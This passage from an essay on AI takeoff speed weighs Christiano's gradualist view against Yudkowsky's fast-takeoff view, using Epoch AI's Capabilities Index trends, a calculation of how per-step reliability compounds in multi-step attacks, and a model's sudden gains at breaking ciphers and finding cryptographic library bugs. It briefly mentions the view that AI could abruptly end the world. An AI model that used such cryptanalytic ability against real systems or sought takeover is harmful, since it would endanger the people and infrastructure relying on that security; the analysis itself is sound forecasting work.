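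This rise doesn't require a sudden improvement in the underlying ability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in 82% of attempts. Steady progress in avoiding mistakes would look like a jump in the number of schemes broken, just as steady progress in aeroplanes looked like a jump in the transatlantic record.

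Broader measures have risen more evenly. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, so the index stayed close to its trend while cryptanalytic skill rose sharply.

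Gradualists can point out that this is what the averaging example predicts. A dramatic advance in one field barely affected a broad measure of capability, and although that measure has grown faster since 2024, it did not jump. The growth also sped up while companies were investing heavily, which fits Christiano's view.

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that an average smooths out jumps like this. If the ability that matters most is doing AI research, the index could stay on trend while that ability jumps. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend until the world abruptly ends, so a steady trend is only weak evidence against his view, and it isn't evidence for it either. Christiano complained in their exchange that Yudkowsky claimed later events as confirmation without having said in advance what he expected.

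Both sides can also find support in how the new skill developed. Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found mathematical flaws in ciphers. Anthropic also lists recent results on open mathematical problems by its own models and those of Google and OpenAI. The advance in cryptanalysis therefore seems to have come at least partly from a broader improvement in mathematics and programming, as we would expect if many tasks share a common core. But if that improvement had been sudden and had covered most tasks, Epoch's index should have jumped as well.
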